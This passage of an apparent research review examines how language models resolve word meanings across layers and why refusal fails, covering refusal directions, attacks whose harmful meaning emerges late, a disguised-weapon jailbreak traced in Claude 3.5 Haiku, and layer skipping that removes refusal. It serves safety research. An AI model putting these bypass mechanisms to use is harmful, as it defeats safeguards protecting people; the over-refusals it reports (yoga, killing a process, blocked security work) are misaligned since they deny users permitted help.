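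It is less certain that the distances reflect the word's sense. One of the pairs was "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". In both sentences the clue comes after "bank", so the model's state for "bank" cannot contain it, and the two states differ only because of the preceding words. For comparison, Scott and colleagues measured sentences with the same words in a different order, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", and found much smaller distances. But sharing all their words would make the states more similar anyway. A better comparison would use one sense of "bank" in two unrelated sentences. Rivière and Trott avoided the problem of late clues by using only clues that come before the ambiguous word.

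Some search engines and other programs compare late-layer states to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. If the pattern holds, these programs may treat two senses as closer than the model's own predictions indicate. Middle-layer states might work better, but Scott and colleagues did not test such a program.

Reading a word's meaning from a single layer can also mislead researchers. If they looked only at layer 6 in Gemma, they would conclude that the model had taken the ribbon for a weapon. Near the top, they might find the right sense of "bank" even though the model answered wrongly, because that sense had emerged too late to be used. To explain an answer, researchers need to know at which layer the sense emerged and at which layers later tokens drew on it.

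### Giving the prompt twice

A user can give a model a second reading by sending the whole prompt twice, as Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, did. The second copy has an advantage because all of the first copy comes before it. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) shows this by dividing the table of permitted attention into blocks:

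| | Can draw on the first copy | Can draw on the second copy |
|---|---|---|
| A word in the first copy | Itself and earlier words | Nothing |
| A word in the second copy | Every word | Itself and earlier words |

When the deer sentence appears twice in the input, the second "the deer" can draw on the first "ran". The model's states for the first "the deer" do not change, so later text could still pick up the old reading from them. Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026) also repeat the input in their research paper *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, and measure only the second copy so that each state can reflect the whole input.

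Leviathan and colleagues tested seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek on seven benchmarks in February and March 2025. They ran the three multiple-choice benchmarks both with the question first and with the answer options first, giving ten tests per model. When the models answered without reasoning, repeating the prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 of the 70 tests and significantly lowered it in none. The significance threshold was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only a handful of such results, with about as many losses as gains.

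The largest reported gain came from a task made to suit the method, in which the model gets a list of 50 names and then has to give the 25th. Repeating the prompt raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite from 21.3% to 97.3%. The model processes the first copy of the names before it knows the question, but it already has the question when it processes the second. Results on multiple-choice tests also fit this explanation, since the gains were larger when the answer options came before the question than when the model could already use the question while processing the options. Adding full stops until the prompt was as long as two copies brought no improvement, so length alone wasn't the cause.

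When the models reasoned step by step, repeating the prompt helped in 5 of 28 tests, hurt in 1 and made no significant difference in the other 22. Leviathan and colleagues expected this, because written reasoning often starts by restating the prompt anyway.

Other results are less consistent. *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that repeating the question helped in most cases, with some exceptions for ChatGPT. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating only the question neither helped nor hurt on three sets of reading questions. This may be because the model can already use the whole passage to interpret a question placed after it, so a second copy adds little.

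The position of a question can greatly affect accuracy when something long separates it from the answer. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) tested models that take images as well as text. On one test, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 35.1% of the question groups correctly when the question followed the image, but only 27.0% when it came first. The early question changed how the model processed the image. But accuracy hardly changed when the researchers blocked the answer's attention to that question, so the answer had not been drawing on it directly. Repeating both the question and the image raised scores on another test by up to 19 points over the best order without repetition.

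Repetition helps when a word comes too early in the sentence to draw on later context. It helps less when the model settles the word's sense in too late a layer, because a token in the second copy at layer 12 still draws on states from layer 11, in either copy. If the model needs 15 layers to settle the sense of "bank", a second copy does not by itself make that sense available at an earlier layer. It might help indirectly, since the second "bank" can draw on the question and two copies of the clue, and so might settle sooner. Leviathan and colleagues tested neither ambiguous words nor garden-path sentences, so there is no measurement of this yet.

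## Refusal and words whose meaning changes with context

In the "bank" questions, Gemma sometimes identified the right sense of a word only in layers too late to affect its answer. Refusal might fail for a similar reason. Suppose a model's middle layers determine whether it refuses, but a word in the request takes on a harmful meaning only in later layers. The model could then accept the request because it seemed harmless, but answer it in the harmful sense.

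### The refusal direction

One can treat a state as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the difference between two states as a direction in that space. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal. They ran 13 open chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed, for each token position i and layer l:

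r(i, l) = average state for harmful instructions − average state for harmless instructions

They used only the tokens after the user's text, where the model can draw on the whole request. These tokens belong to the fixed template that introduces the model's reply. They obtained one candidate for each token position and layer, then chose the one that did most to stop refusals when removed and to cause them when added, while changing little else.

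Removing a direction means subtracting the part of each state that points along it. When Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests answered many of them. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Steering a model along the refusal direction is a good way to control refusal, but that direction is probably only part of what produces it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 11 categories of refusal have distinct directions, although steering a model along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

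### A harmful meaning that appears late

In *In-Context Representation Hijacking*, Yona, Sarid and colleagues (2025) examined requests that an attack had led Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answer. They found that a word in these requests still decoded as harmless at layer 12, where refusal is easiest to control, and decoded as harmful only in later layers.

They suggest two explanations. The early-check explanation is that refusal depends on what the model has worked out by about layer 12. At that point, the tokens after the request can draw only on the word's layer-11 state, which still carries the harmless meaning. Software has a similar fault if it verifies a file and then reopens it for use, because someone can alter the file in between.

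According to the mixed-meaning explanation, the model's internal state for the word holds both meanings at once, and the harmful meaning is strong enough to shape the answer but too weak to trigger a refusal.

Other work on refusal suggests a missing-link explanation, in which the model does recognise the harm but the recognition doesn't lead to refusal.

The decoded meanings don't show which of these explanations is right, because Yona and colleagues averaged them over 29 requests, all of which the model answered. If the meaning changes just as late in requests that the model refuses, timing can't explain why it refuses some and answers others. Also, an intervention works best at layer 12, but that need not be the layer that determines whether the model refuses. A change made there has 20 more layers in which to take effect.

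The "bank" experiments suggested a critical window after which a word's sense could no longer affect the answer. Here the late meaning does affect the answer, so the early-check explanation also requires the window for refusal to close before the window for the answer. Nobody has measured both windows in the same requests.

### Whether a late harm signal can still cause refusal

The best support for an early check comes from Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer model for English and Indian languages. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, took harmful requests that the model had answered and added a harm signal, the average difference between harmful and harmless requests, to its states at every step of the reply. Adding it at layer 8 turned 93% of the answers into refusals, compared with 80% at layer 10, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. A separate test at layer 10 gave 65%,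 so the numbers are rough, but the decline is steep.

However, a signal added near the top of a model has fewer layers left in which to affect anything, including the answer. The results would support an early check only if the signal lost its effect on refusal at an earlier layer than its effect on the rest of the reply, and Kompella and Mahajan did not test that.

Other results show that refusal can change well after layer 12. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) studied models that skip some layers for some tokens to save computation, including FlexiDepth, which is built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. At layer 16 of FlexiDepth, a probe could already separate harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of 0.946. (AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Li and Harris then changed whether a single later layer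 ran while the model processed the prompt. Skipping a layer turned six refusals into harmful answers, and running a layer that the model would have skipped turned one harmful answer into a refusal. Another 170 refusals stayed the same.

Seven reversals are few, but they are evidence against the idea that refusal is always final by layer 12. In the two cases that Li and Harris describe in detail, the probe at layer 16 had classified the request as harmful by a wide margin. A weak or mixed harm signal therefore probably did not cause those two failures, and a missing link explains them better.

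Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, swapped parts of Llama-3.1-8B's internal states between matched requests. Removing harmful content reliably weakened the refusal signal below layer 15, but not at layer 16. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that this model commits to refusal early.

This result does not support the early-check explanation, because the attack would need an acceptance that is hard to undo. By layer 16 a refusal seems to be hard to undo, but adding harmful content there still strengthened the refusal signal.

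Refusal also becomes visible in the late layers. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, measured how much the attention step and the small network (MLP) in each layer push a model towards words of refusal. They compared 18 models before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Harmful and harmless requests were already easy to tell apart before this training, especially from attention in the early layers, and the training did not systematically improve that. The training did strengthen the MLPs' push towards refusal in all 18 models, and the share of that push from the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%.

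The later layers' effect on refusal could still depend on a decision made in earlier layers. Weng and colleagues tested this by altering the early attention steps, which changed the refusal signal. When they then restored the original output of the later networks, much of that change disappeared. Harm information that arrives early therefore affects refusal partly through later layers. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) also found no single early check. Replacing the output of one attention head at a time only occasionally stopped a model from refusing a harmless request, and the replacements that worked were all in late layers.

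Together, these results make a strict early check unlikely. A weaker version is still plausible, in which a harm signal counts for less the later it appears.

### Recognising harm without refusing

The missing-link explanation depends on the model representing harm and refusal separately. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found a harm direction at the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the template that follows. To show that the two directions have different effects, the researchers asked models whether a harmless instruction could cause harm. Adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

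In a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by directly eliciting refusal words. If so, the "No" is weak evidence about the model's judgement, because the model could have answered "No" even if the refusal direction had changed that judgement. The change caused by the harm direction is harder to explain this way.

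In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the harm and refusal directions at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The directions were most similar near layer 12 and nearly at right angles by layer 27. This is consistent with a missing link between the two, because a state in the upper layers can move along the harm direction without moving along the refusal direction.

It also suggests how the early-check and missing-link explanations could work together. A word that is still harmless at layer 12 sets off neither signal, and if it becomes harmful later, the harm signal no longer leads to refusal. This is only a conjecture, because it combines results from two versions of Llama and two kinds of measurement.

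Chua and colleagues also compared three published attacks at layer 27. The first suppressed refusal but left the harm signal in place, as the missing-link explanation predicts. The second suppressed the harm signal but left refusal active, and the model still complied, so an active refusal direction at that layer is evidently not always enough to make the model refuse. The third suppressed both. Weng and colleagues likewise found that some successful attacks weakened both recognition and refusal while others mainly weakened refusal, so a single explanation is unlikely to cover every attack.

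### Models that repeat their layers

The gap between harm and refusal is easiest to see in recurrent-depth models, which run the same block of layers several times. The operator chooses the number of repetitions, or loops, and fewer loops cost less. With h as the state and x as the input, each loop computes:

h(k+1) = f(h(k), x)

In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a recurrent-depth model stops before completing its usual number of loops. The table gives results in per cent for Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, which normally runs four loops. Some replies neither refused nor gave real help.

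| Loops | Harmful requests refused | Harmful requests given real help | Harmless requests refused | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6 | 62.2 | 17.3 | 30.8 |
| 2 | 70.5 | 20.5 | 6.2 | 69.2 |
| 3 | 85.7 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 79.2 |
| 4 | 87.3 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 77.5 |

After one loop, a probe could already distinguish harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of 0.967, compared with 0.986 after four loops. The behavioural result is more reliable at two loops than at one, because the researchers discarded many garbled replies at one loop and almost none at two.

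The refusal direction took longer to settle. Azizi and colleagues compared the direction after each loop with the direction after the last loop. After one loop the cosine similarity was 0.49, where 1 means identical directions. When they added the final direction to the one-loop state, refusals of harmful requests rose from 32% to 91% and refusals of harmless ones from 49% to 69%. In the two other models they tried, the same change raised both rates by similar amounts, so it did not restore their ability to treat the two kinds of request differently.

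Harm is readable first and refusal comes later, the reverse of the order in the early-check explanation. This favours the explanation that a link is missing. But the requests were harmful in plain words, so the model had the evidence from the start. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a harmful meaning takes several layers to emerge.

Ordinary models may also behave differently. When Azizi and colleagues removed two of the 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B, the model kept 63% of its accuracy in mathematics but 89% of its refusal gap, the difference between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. In Ouro-1.4B-Thinking at one loop, refusal held up less well than mathematics.

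Further training can also weaken a model's refusals while its activations still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) examined three coding models after further training on harmful examples had weakened their refusals. Probes on the late layers still separated the two kinds of request with an AUC above 0.97. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the same pattern after further training on harmless data.

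Saying that these models "recognise" harm may be an overstatement. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* used new probes for the retrained models, and a new probe can detect information even if retraining has moved it, while the rest of the model may still depend on its old location. Azizi and colleagues saw something like this after one loop, where a new probe scored 0.967 and the final refusal direction only 0.887. A state can therefore contain information about harm in a form that refusal does not use.

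### What refusal responds to

A word's new meaning can trigger refusal only if it affects the information refusal depends on. Reblitz-Richardson found that four open models differ in this respect.

In OLMo-3-7B, refusal depends mainly on a narrow harm signal. Reblitz-Richardson took 42 pairs of matched requests and swapped increasing numbers of directions that represent moral content between the two requests in each pair. Swapping 1, 3, 8 and 16 directions reproduced 5%, 46%, 59% and 66% of a full swap's effect on moral judgement, but 3%, 27%, 22% and 24% of its effect on refusal. Adding directions beyond the first three therefore increased the effect on judgement but not on refusal, which is close to a missing link between the two. However, the difference between 66% and 24% was not statistically reliable, and in a related test OLMo refused only about 17% of even the most severe requests.

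Llama-3.1-8B draws on moral content more broadly. At layer 12, the same kind of swap reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement. This makes a narrow check for one harmful concept less likely in that model, but it doesn't by itself favour any of the three explanations.

In GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, refusal correlates with the harm signal, but this doesn't show that the signal causes refusal. Editing the model's reasoning made it refuse all 7 harmless requests and answer 6 of the 10 harmful requests it had refused, so an early check on the prompt cannot have been final in those cases. Qwen2.5-7B seems to use more than a single harm signal, but 19 pairs were too few to determine how much more.

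Refusal also depends on more than the presence of forbidden words. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) predicted which cybersecurity requests models would refuse with an AUC of 0.827 using numerical summaries of each request's meaning, but only 0.572 using keyword-based features. Models still make mistakes that look like a word-level check, such as refusing to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. This is the reverse of the attack, because the context makes a violent word harmless but the model refuses anyway.

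### An experiment that could separate the explanations

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates cannot show whether a model's harm signal is damaged or its connection to refusal is broken. A damaged signal calls for more or better safety data, while a broken connection calls for repairing how the model uses the signal. The researchers tried to tell the two apart with a probe but withdrew the result because the probe was unreliable.

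Activation patching would be more direct. Researchers could take requests that the model answers because a word's harmful meaning emerges late, and change that word's state in three ways. The explanations predict different results:

| Change | Early check | Mixed meaning | Missing link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the word's late state into an early layer | More refusals | Little change | Little change |
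| In late layers only, use the word's state from a plainly worded request | Little change | More refusals | Little change |
| In all layers, use the word's state from a plainly worded request | More refusals | More refusals | Little change |

Researchers would have to choose the layers in advance, unlike in the "bank" study, which counted a success if any combination of layers worked. The "late" layers would also have to be ones that still affect the answer. Swaps with unrelated words would show whether disturbing the state is enough by itself to change whether the model refuses. Researchers could avoid dangerous content by first training a model to refuse a harmless topic.

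### Training harm and refusal to go together

The defence in *HARC* follows from the missing-link explanation. Chua and colleagues trained models so that harmful requests activate both the harm and the refusal direction, and harmless requests activate neither. Let p(harm) and p(refuse) measure how far a state points along each direction, and let m be a target value. The penalty for a harmful request is then:

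max(0, m − p(harm)) + max(0, m − p(refuse))

This penalty applied to the prompt and the first 32 tokens of the reply. Models often detect that an answer is harmful while writing it, but usually too late to stop, because safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens.

The average success rate of four attacks fell from 43.0% to 9.2% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% in Qwen2.5-7B. General ability hardly changed. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful, Llama's refusals fell from 10.9% to 3.5%. With another defence, RepBend, Llama resisted slightly more attacks but refused 87.8% of those harmless requests.

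One of the four attacks still succeeded 29% of the time on Llama, down from 35%. It produced almost no harm signal in the prompt, and the training can only strengthen an existing signal. *HARC* might still help if a word's meaning becomes harmful in a late layer, because it trained layers 25 to 28 of Llama's 32. Chua and colleagues did not test this case or attackers who know about the defence. People with access to the weights could undo the defence with about 160 harmful training examples.

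Kompella and Mahajan tried to repair refusal in Sarvam-30B by scaling the outputs of some of its components. They found that attention in the last layer pushes against refusal. Halving its output turned 54% of the harmful answers into refusals and affected only 1 of 35 harmless requests. It also raised perplexity on ordinary text by 9%. Doubling the output of the component that promotes refusal more than doubled perplexity and degraded the replies.

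### Keeping refusal when models use less computation

Li and Harris also use the name *SafeDepth* for their method, which they trained to choose which layers to run based on whether the final answer was safe. It improves on FlexiDepth, but the full Llama model is a harder comparison. The first three rows and the last row are percentages.

| | Full model | FlexiDepth | SafeDepth |
|---|---|---|---|
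| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | 8.3 | 41.7 | 30.2 |
| Harmless requests refused, XSTest | 4.4 | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| Maths problems solved | 70.4 | 65.7 | 66.6 |
| Computation on WildJailbreak (trillions of operations) | 4.0 | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| General knowledge test, MMLU | 67.0 | 65.5 | 58.8 |

SafeDepth used 30% less computation than the full model on mathematics. On the harmful requests, it used more computation than the full model because its replies were about twice as long, and it gave harmful answers more than three times as often. SafeDepth makes layer skipping less dangerous, but it is not a substitute for running the full model.

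Azizi and colleagues applied safety training to recurrent-depth models at a randomly chosen loop for each example, whereas the usual method trains only the last loop. In Ouro-1.4B running one loop, both methods reduced harmful help from 27% to about 1%, but the usual method did so by refusing 86.5% of harmless requests. Random-depth training lowered that to 58.5%, which is still far too high for practical use. With two loops, the model trained at random depths refused 27.5% of harmless requests, compared with 15.1% before any extra training. Its accuracy in mathematics stayed at 78.3% with all four loops but fell from 43.3% to 30.0% with one.

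The result supports the idea that refusal must be available wherever the model may stop, but it doesn't show that training at many depths would make refusal respond to a meaning that appears late.

### Checks outside the model

Companies that offer models to the public supplement the model's own refusals with other safeguards. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the model's written refusal from a classifier that can stop a request before or during the reply and a filter that acts on the finished output. On a set of difficult harmless requests, Claude Opus 5 wrote a refusal to 6.2%, and the classifier blocked another 17.4%. About three quarters of the apparent refusals therefore came from the classifier, so tests of a public service may reveal little about the model's own refusal mechanism.

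Anthropic runs separate classifiers alongside Claude Fable 5 to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. It deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless too, which it calls a safety margin. This margin is larger than for earlier models, so the classifiers block more work by legitimate users, including security professionals. Anthropic also uses access controls, safety training and monitoring after the fact.

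A separate classifier could help when a harmful meaning emerges only in late layers, because it produces its output after its own last layer. But it may not detect the harmful meaning at all, or may have learned to ignore it. An output filter has an easier task when the reply states the harmful content plainly.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* describes a further check, Latent Guard, which uses the model's internal harm signal to classify a request, whether or not the model refuses it. On one group of attacks against Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated classifier. Latent Guard could catch a request that the model represents as harmful but still answers, though it would miss one whose harmful meaning has not reached the state it examines.

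## Words assembled from pieces, and a request recognised too late

Language models make a small revision whenever the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits a word. Llama-2's tokenizer splits "patrolling" into "pat" and "rolling", neither of which has anything to do with guarding a place. It splits "Northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Because of causal attention, the state for the last piece of "patrolling" is the first that can contain the meaning of the whole word.

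### The whole word at its last piece

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for representations of whole words in the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B. They compared 10,000 English words with nonwords made by shuffling the pieces of real words while keeping each piece in its usual position. A simple classifier used the model's internal state at the last piece to distinguish words from nonwords. Its accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers but reached 89% at layer 13. Using the second-to-last piece, it reached only 61%, so it wasn't just detecting pieces that often occur together.

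They also split words that are normally a single token, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and checked which word in the vocabulary the last piece's state most resembled. By layer 15, the closest match was the original word more than 80% of the time. When they introduced a typing error instead, the closest match was the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time. For words that always take several tokens, they used Patchscopes to copy the last piece's state into a prompt where the model had to repeat the word. The model repeated 64% of the words correctly with states from layers 5 to 7, but it could not repeat 22.6% of them with a state from any layer.

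The small network (MLP) in each layer seems to supply much of the whole word. When Kaplan and colleagues removed the MLP outputs that resembled the word, the last piece's state matched the original word in 18% of cases instead of 85%. Some of that drop is expected, because the test removes the word and then looks for it. A second test is more informative because the model had to use the word, by naming the capitals of countries whose names the researchers had split in two. It scored 88% normally, 74% when they removed random MLP outputs, and 41% when they removed those that resembled the country's name.

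### How the pieces combine

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced the start of this process to the second layer of Llama-2-7B. They compared pairs of split words that share a piece. The model assembles "po" and "or" into something close to its normal state for "poor", but does badly with "err" and "or". Copying the second layer's attention output for "or" from the first word into the second closed 53% of the gap between them. When the two words shared their first piece instead, as in "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the MLP output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in information about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last one.

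The same two stages appeared in all twelve models they tested, within the first 6% to 30% of the layers. This is earlier than the layers at which Kaplan and colleagues could decode many of the words. The two results are compatible because a state can contain the information used to build a word before that state resembles the finished word.

The model sometimes fails to assemble a word from its pieces. After "advanced" was split into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted sensible continuations such as "technology". After "advance" and "d", it predicted "raft", as if "advance" were complete and "d" began the word "draft". A probe on the early layers distinguished successful splits from failed ones with an AUC of 0.94, or 0.97 when the words appeared in natural text. But Busigin and Pinter left out the middle 60% of cases, so the probe only had to separate clear successes from clear failures.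 They also studied only words that normally fit in one token, and models may process rare words and names that are always split differently.

Models can even rebuild words from single characters. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split ordinary test questions into single-character tokens and gave them to three models. They could decode between 51% and 97% of the original tokens from the best layer, depending on the model and the test. Accuracy fell by less than 10 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, but by more than 30 in Llama-3.2-3B.

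Timing may matter more than the number of words a model recovers. Llama recovered more words than Qwen, but it recovered only about a quarter in its early layers and most of the rest much later. Removing the early ones badly damaged its answers, whereas removing words from the later layers made little difference. This resembles the "bank" errors, in which the right sense could emerge too late for the answer to use it. Yang and colleagues caution that no single part of the models' design explains the differences between model families.

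Most of this evidence is from English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found that early layers also assemble words in other languages. Further training improved this assembly in Arabic and German but left words more fragmented in Chinese.

### What remains of the pieces

As a model combines several tokens into a word, its hidden state at the last token loses information about the separate tokens. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained probes to predict the current token and its neighbours from a single hidden state. They tested the probes on Llama-2-7B with about 80,000 multi-token words from Wikipedia. In the early layers, the probes' accuracy on both the current and the preceding tokens dropped sharply at the last token of a word, but not at other tokens. They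 found the same pattern for names such as "Star Wars", and in Llama-3-8B.

If the probes had failed because their training data contained too few words of this kind, they should also have failed on the first and middle pieces, where the drop was much weaker or absent. The information could still be present in a form that these simple probes can't detect.

Forgetting is also a poor way to identify words. Feucht and colleagues scored every sequence of tokens in 500 Wikipedia articles by how much the probes' accuracy fell inside it. Only 44.9% of the sequences this method picked out in Llama-2, and 5% in Llama-3, were words or names. The method also missed more than 98% of the words it should have found.

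The pieces remain available at their own positions. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that models copy text in two ways. Some attention heads attend to the end of a word and copy its meaning, while others copy one token at a time. Disabling the first kind harmed translation but not exact copying. When the researchers disabled 32 heads of the second kind, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it should have repeated exactly.

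A model can therefore use the meaning of "patrolling" without losing its spelling. Ding measured whether the abandoned reading of "the deer" affects later text, but none of these tests measured this for the misleading sense of "pat".

### Attribution graphs

Language models usually assemble a word from its pieces within a few layers, but they can take much longer to assemble the meaning of a request. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied a jailbreak in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, refused only after it had begun to comply. The paper's main tool was the attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead a model to a particular token.

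To draw such a graph, researchers first train a substitute for the model's MLPs. It consists of features, which are similar to those that Hanna and Mueller used, and the version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million of them. Each feature that is active on a given text becomes a node in the graph, along with the input tokens and the likely outputs. An edge shows how much one node, s, directly contributes to another, t:

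edge(s → t) = activity of s × weight from s to t

The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its total input. A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the nodes and edges that most affect the output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report in *Circuit Tracing* that this typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces what the graph explains by about a fifth.

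In a harmless example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". Because the graph describes the substitute model, the researchers have to check it against the real one. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the real model answered "Sacramento".

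### A request that became clear only as the model answered it

Lindsey and colleagues first asked the model directly for instructions to make a weapon, and it refused. The graph showed features for the weapon combining with the word "make" to activate features for making that weapon. Those in turn activated features for harmful requests in general, which led to the refusal. Across 200 harmful prompts, several dozen features regularly contributed to refusals, which suggests a more complicated mechanism than a single refusal direction.

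The jailbreak hid the weapon's name, so the model had to work it out. The model wrote the name and one sentence of general instructions before declining to go into detail.

The model had no internal representation of the weapon as a whole before it wrote the name. Separate processes each promoted a part of the word, and together they made it the most likely output. Consistent with this, the model had about a 10% chance of getting the end of the word wrong. When a tokenizer splits a word, the early layers combine the pieces at the last piece, but here nothing combined the parts until the model had written the name and it became part of the input.

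Even then, the model did not refuse. At the weapon's name, the two most relevant harm features reached only about 30% and 10% of their highest activity on the plain request. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model now represented both the weapon and a request for instructions, but had not connected them. It connected them only when its reply restated what the user wanted, and the features for making the weapon then rose to roughly 80% of their level on the plain request.

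An intervention supports this explanation. When the researchers activated one of the features for making the weapon as soon as its name appeared, the features for harmful requests became active and the model could refuse at once. Strengthening more general features for the weapon raised the chance of an immediate refusal to at most 6%. The model therefore seems to have lacked the connection between the topic and the request. But they had to set the feature to ten times its later activity, so the result shows that this connection can cause a refusal, not that it normally does so by itself.

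### Refusal at the next sentence

After restating the request, the model immediately began a refusal about 5% of the time. One word into the instructions, it switched to refusing in about 30% of completions. Once it had started to list materials, it was very likely to finish the sentence or clause. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to pressure to stay grammatical and consistent with what the model had already written.

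At the start of the next sentence, features for harmful requests combined with features for a new sentence to promote the word "However", which introduced the refusal. The evidence for this step is mixed. When the researchers switched off the new-sentence features but held the model's attention fixed, the model still mostly refused, but without "However". When they also let attention change, it kept complying. The sentence boundary seems to matter, but it works largely through attention, which the graph doesn't explain.

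### A different disguise

A follow-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), which presents its results as preliminary, complicates the explanation. It examined another way of hiding the same weapon's name, and this time the model assembled the name internally and refused at once. However, the graph contained no features for making the weapon, so a model can evidently refuse without connecting the topic to the request in the way the first case suggested.

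The refusal did not show better understanding either. When the researchers used the second disguise to ask how to detect the weapon, the model refused and wrongly implied that the user wanted to make one. It answered the same harmless question when they asked it plainly or used the first disguise. Once the model had begun to refuse, completing the sentence required something objectionable, and making the weapon fitted better than detecting it. The pressure to complete a sentence grammatically can therefore prolong a mistaken refusal as well as a harmful answer. The researchers speculate that the second disguise resembled attacks in the model's training data, but they found no direct evidence.

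### How far the graphs can be trusted

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. Even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model computes. Whatever the features fail to reproduce goes into "error nodes", which have no interpretation. In the second disguise, these nodes supplied much of the input to the harm features, so the cause of the refusal remained hidden.

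The graphs also leave out inactive features, which is a serious gap when the main question is why the model did not refuse. Nor do they explain where the model attends, although the first case seems to depend on attention failing to bring the topic and the request together. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) have since extended the method to explain why a model attends where it does.

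Other groups can apply the basic method to open models with software Anthropic released in May 2025. According to Neuronpedia, a website for this kind of research, several organisations have replicated and extended the earlier work. The jailbreak analysis still covers only one prompt on one small model from 2024.

### Late assembly and revision

The states for the user's request never changed, but later states came to represent a request for help making a weapon, and the model's output changed soon afterwards. For practical purposes, a model has revised its reading once the old one no longer affects the output. By that standard, Claude 3.5 Haiku revised its reading about a sentence late.

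This case therefore differs from the deer sentence, where a wrong reading forms early and lingers, because the model had not yet formed the reading that would have made it refuse. Once it had, the remaining delay came from commitment to a half-written sentence rather than to a harmless interpretation. Training a model to break off mid-reply might shorten that delay, but it would not help the model recognise the request sooner.

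The attacker gained a little, since the plain request produced no instructions. But the model stopped after one general sentence, and with slight changes to the wording it was likely to refuse before giving any instructions.

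## The first words of a reply and the safety that depends on them

Claude 3.5 Haiku kept complying until the end of its sentence, even after it had connected the weapon with the request. This commitment to a reply is easy to confuse with commitment to a harmless reading, in which a model complies because it has misunderstood the request. A model committed to a reply may comply even when it has read the request correctly, because compliance is the most likely continuation of the text.

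### How far into a reply safety training reaches

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured token by token how much safety training changes what a model writes. They took a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful answers to 330 requests and compared how Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B predicted each token before and after safety training, given the request and the answer so far. They measured the difference between the two predictions by relative entropy, as Levy did for a listener's expectations before and after a word. The difference was much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones, so once part of a harmful answer was in place, the safety-trained model would continue it much as the version without safety training would.

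Such shallow training can still make harmful answers rare. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so if training pushes the first token's probability close to zero, the whole answer's probability is close to zero too, even if the other tokens' probabilities don't change.

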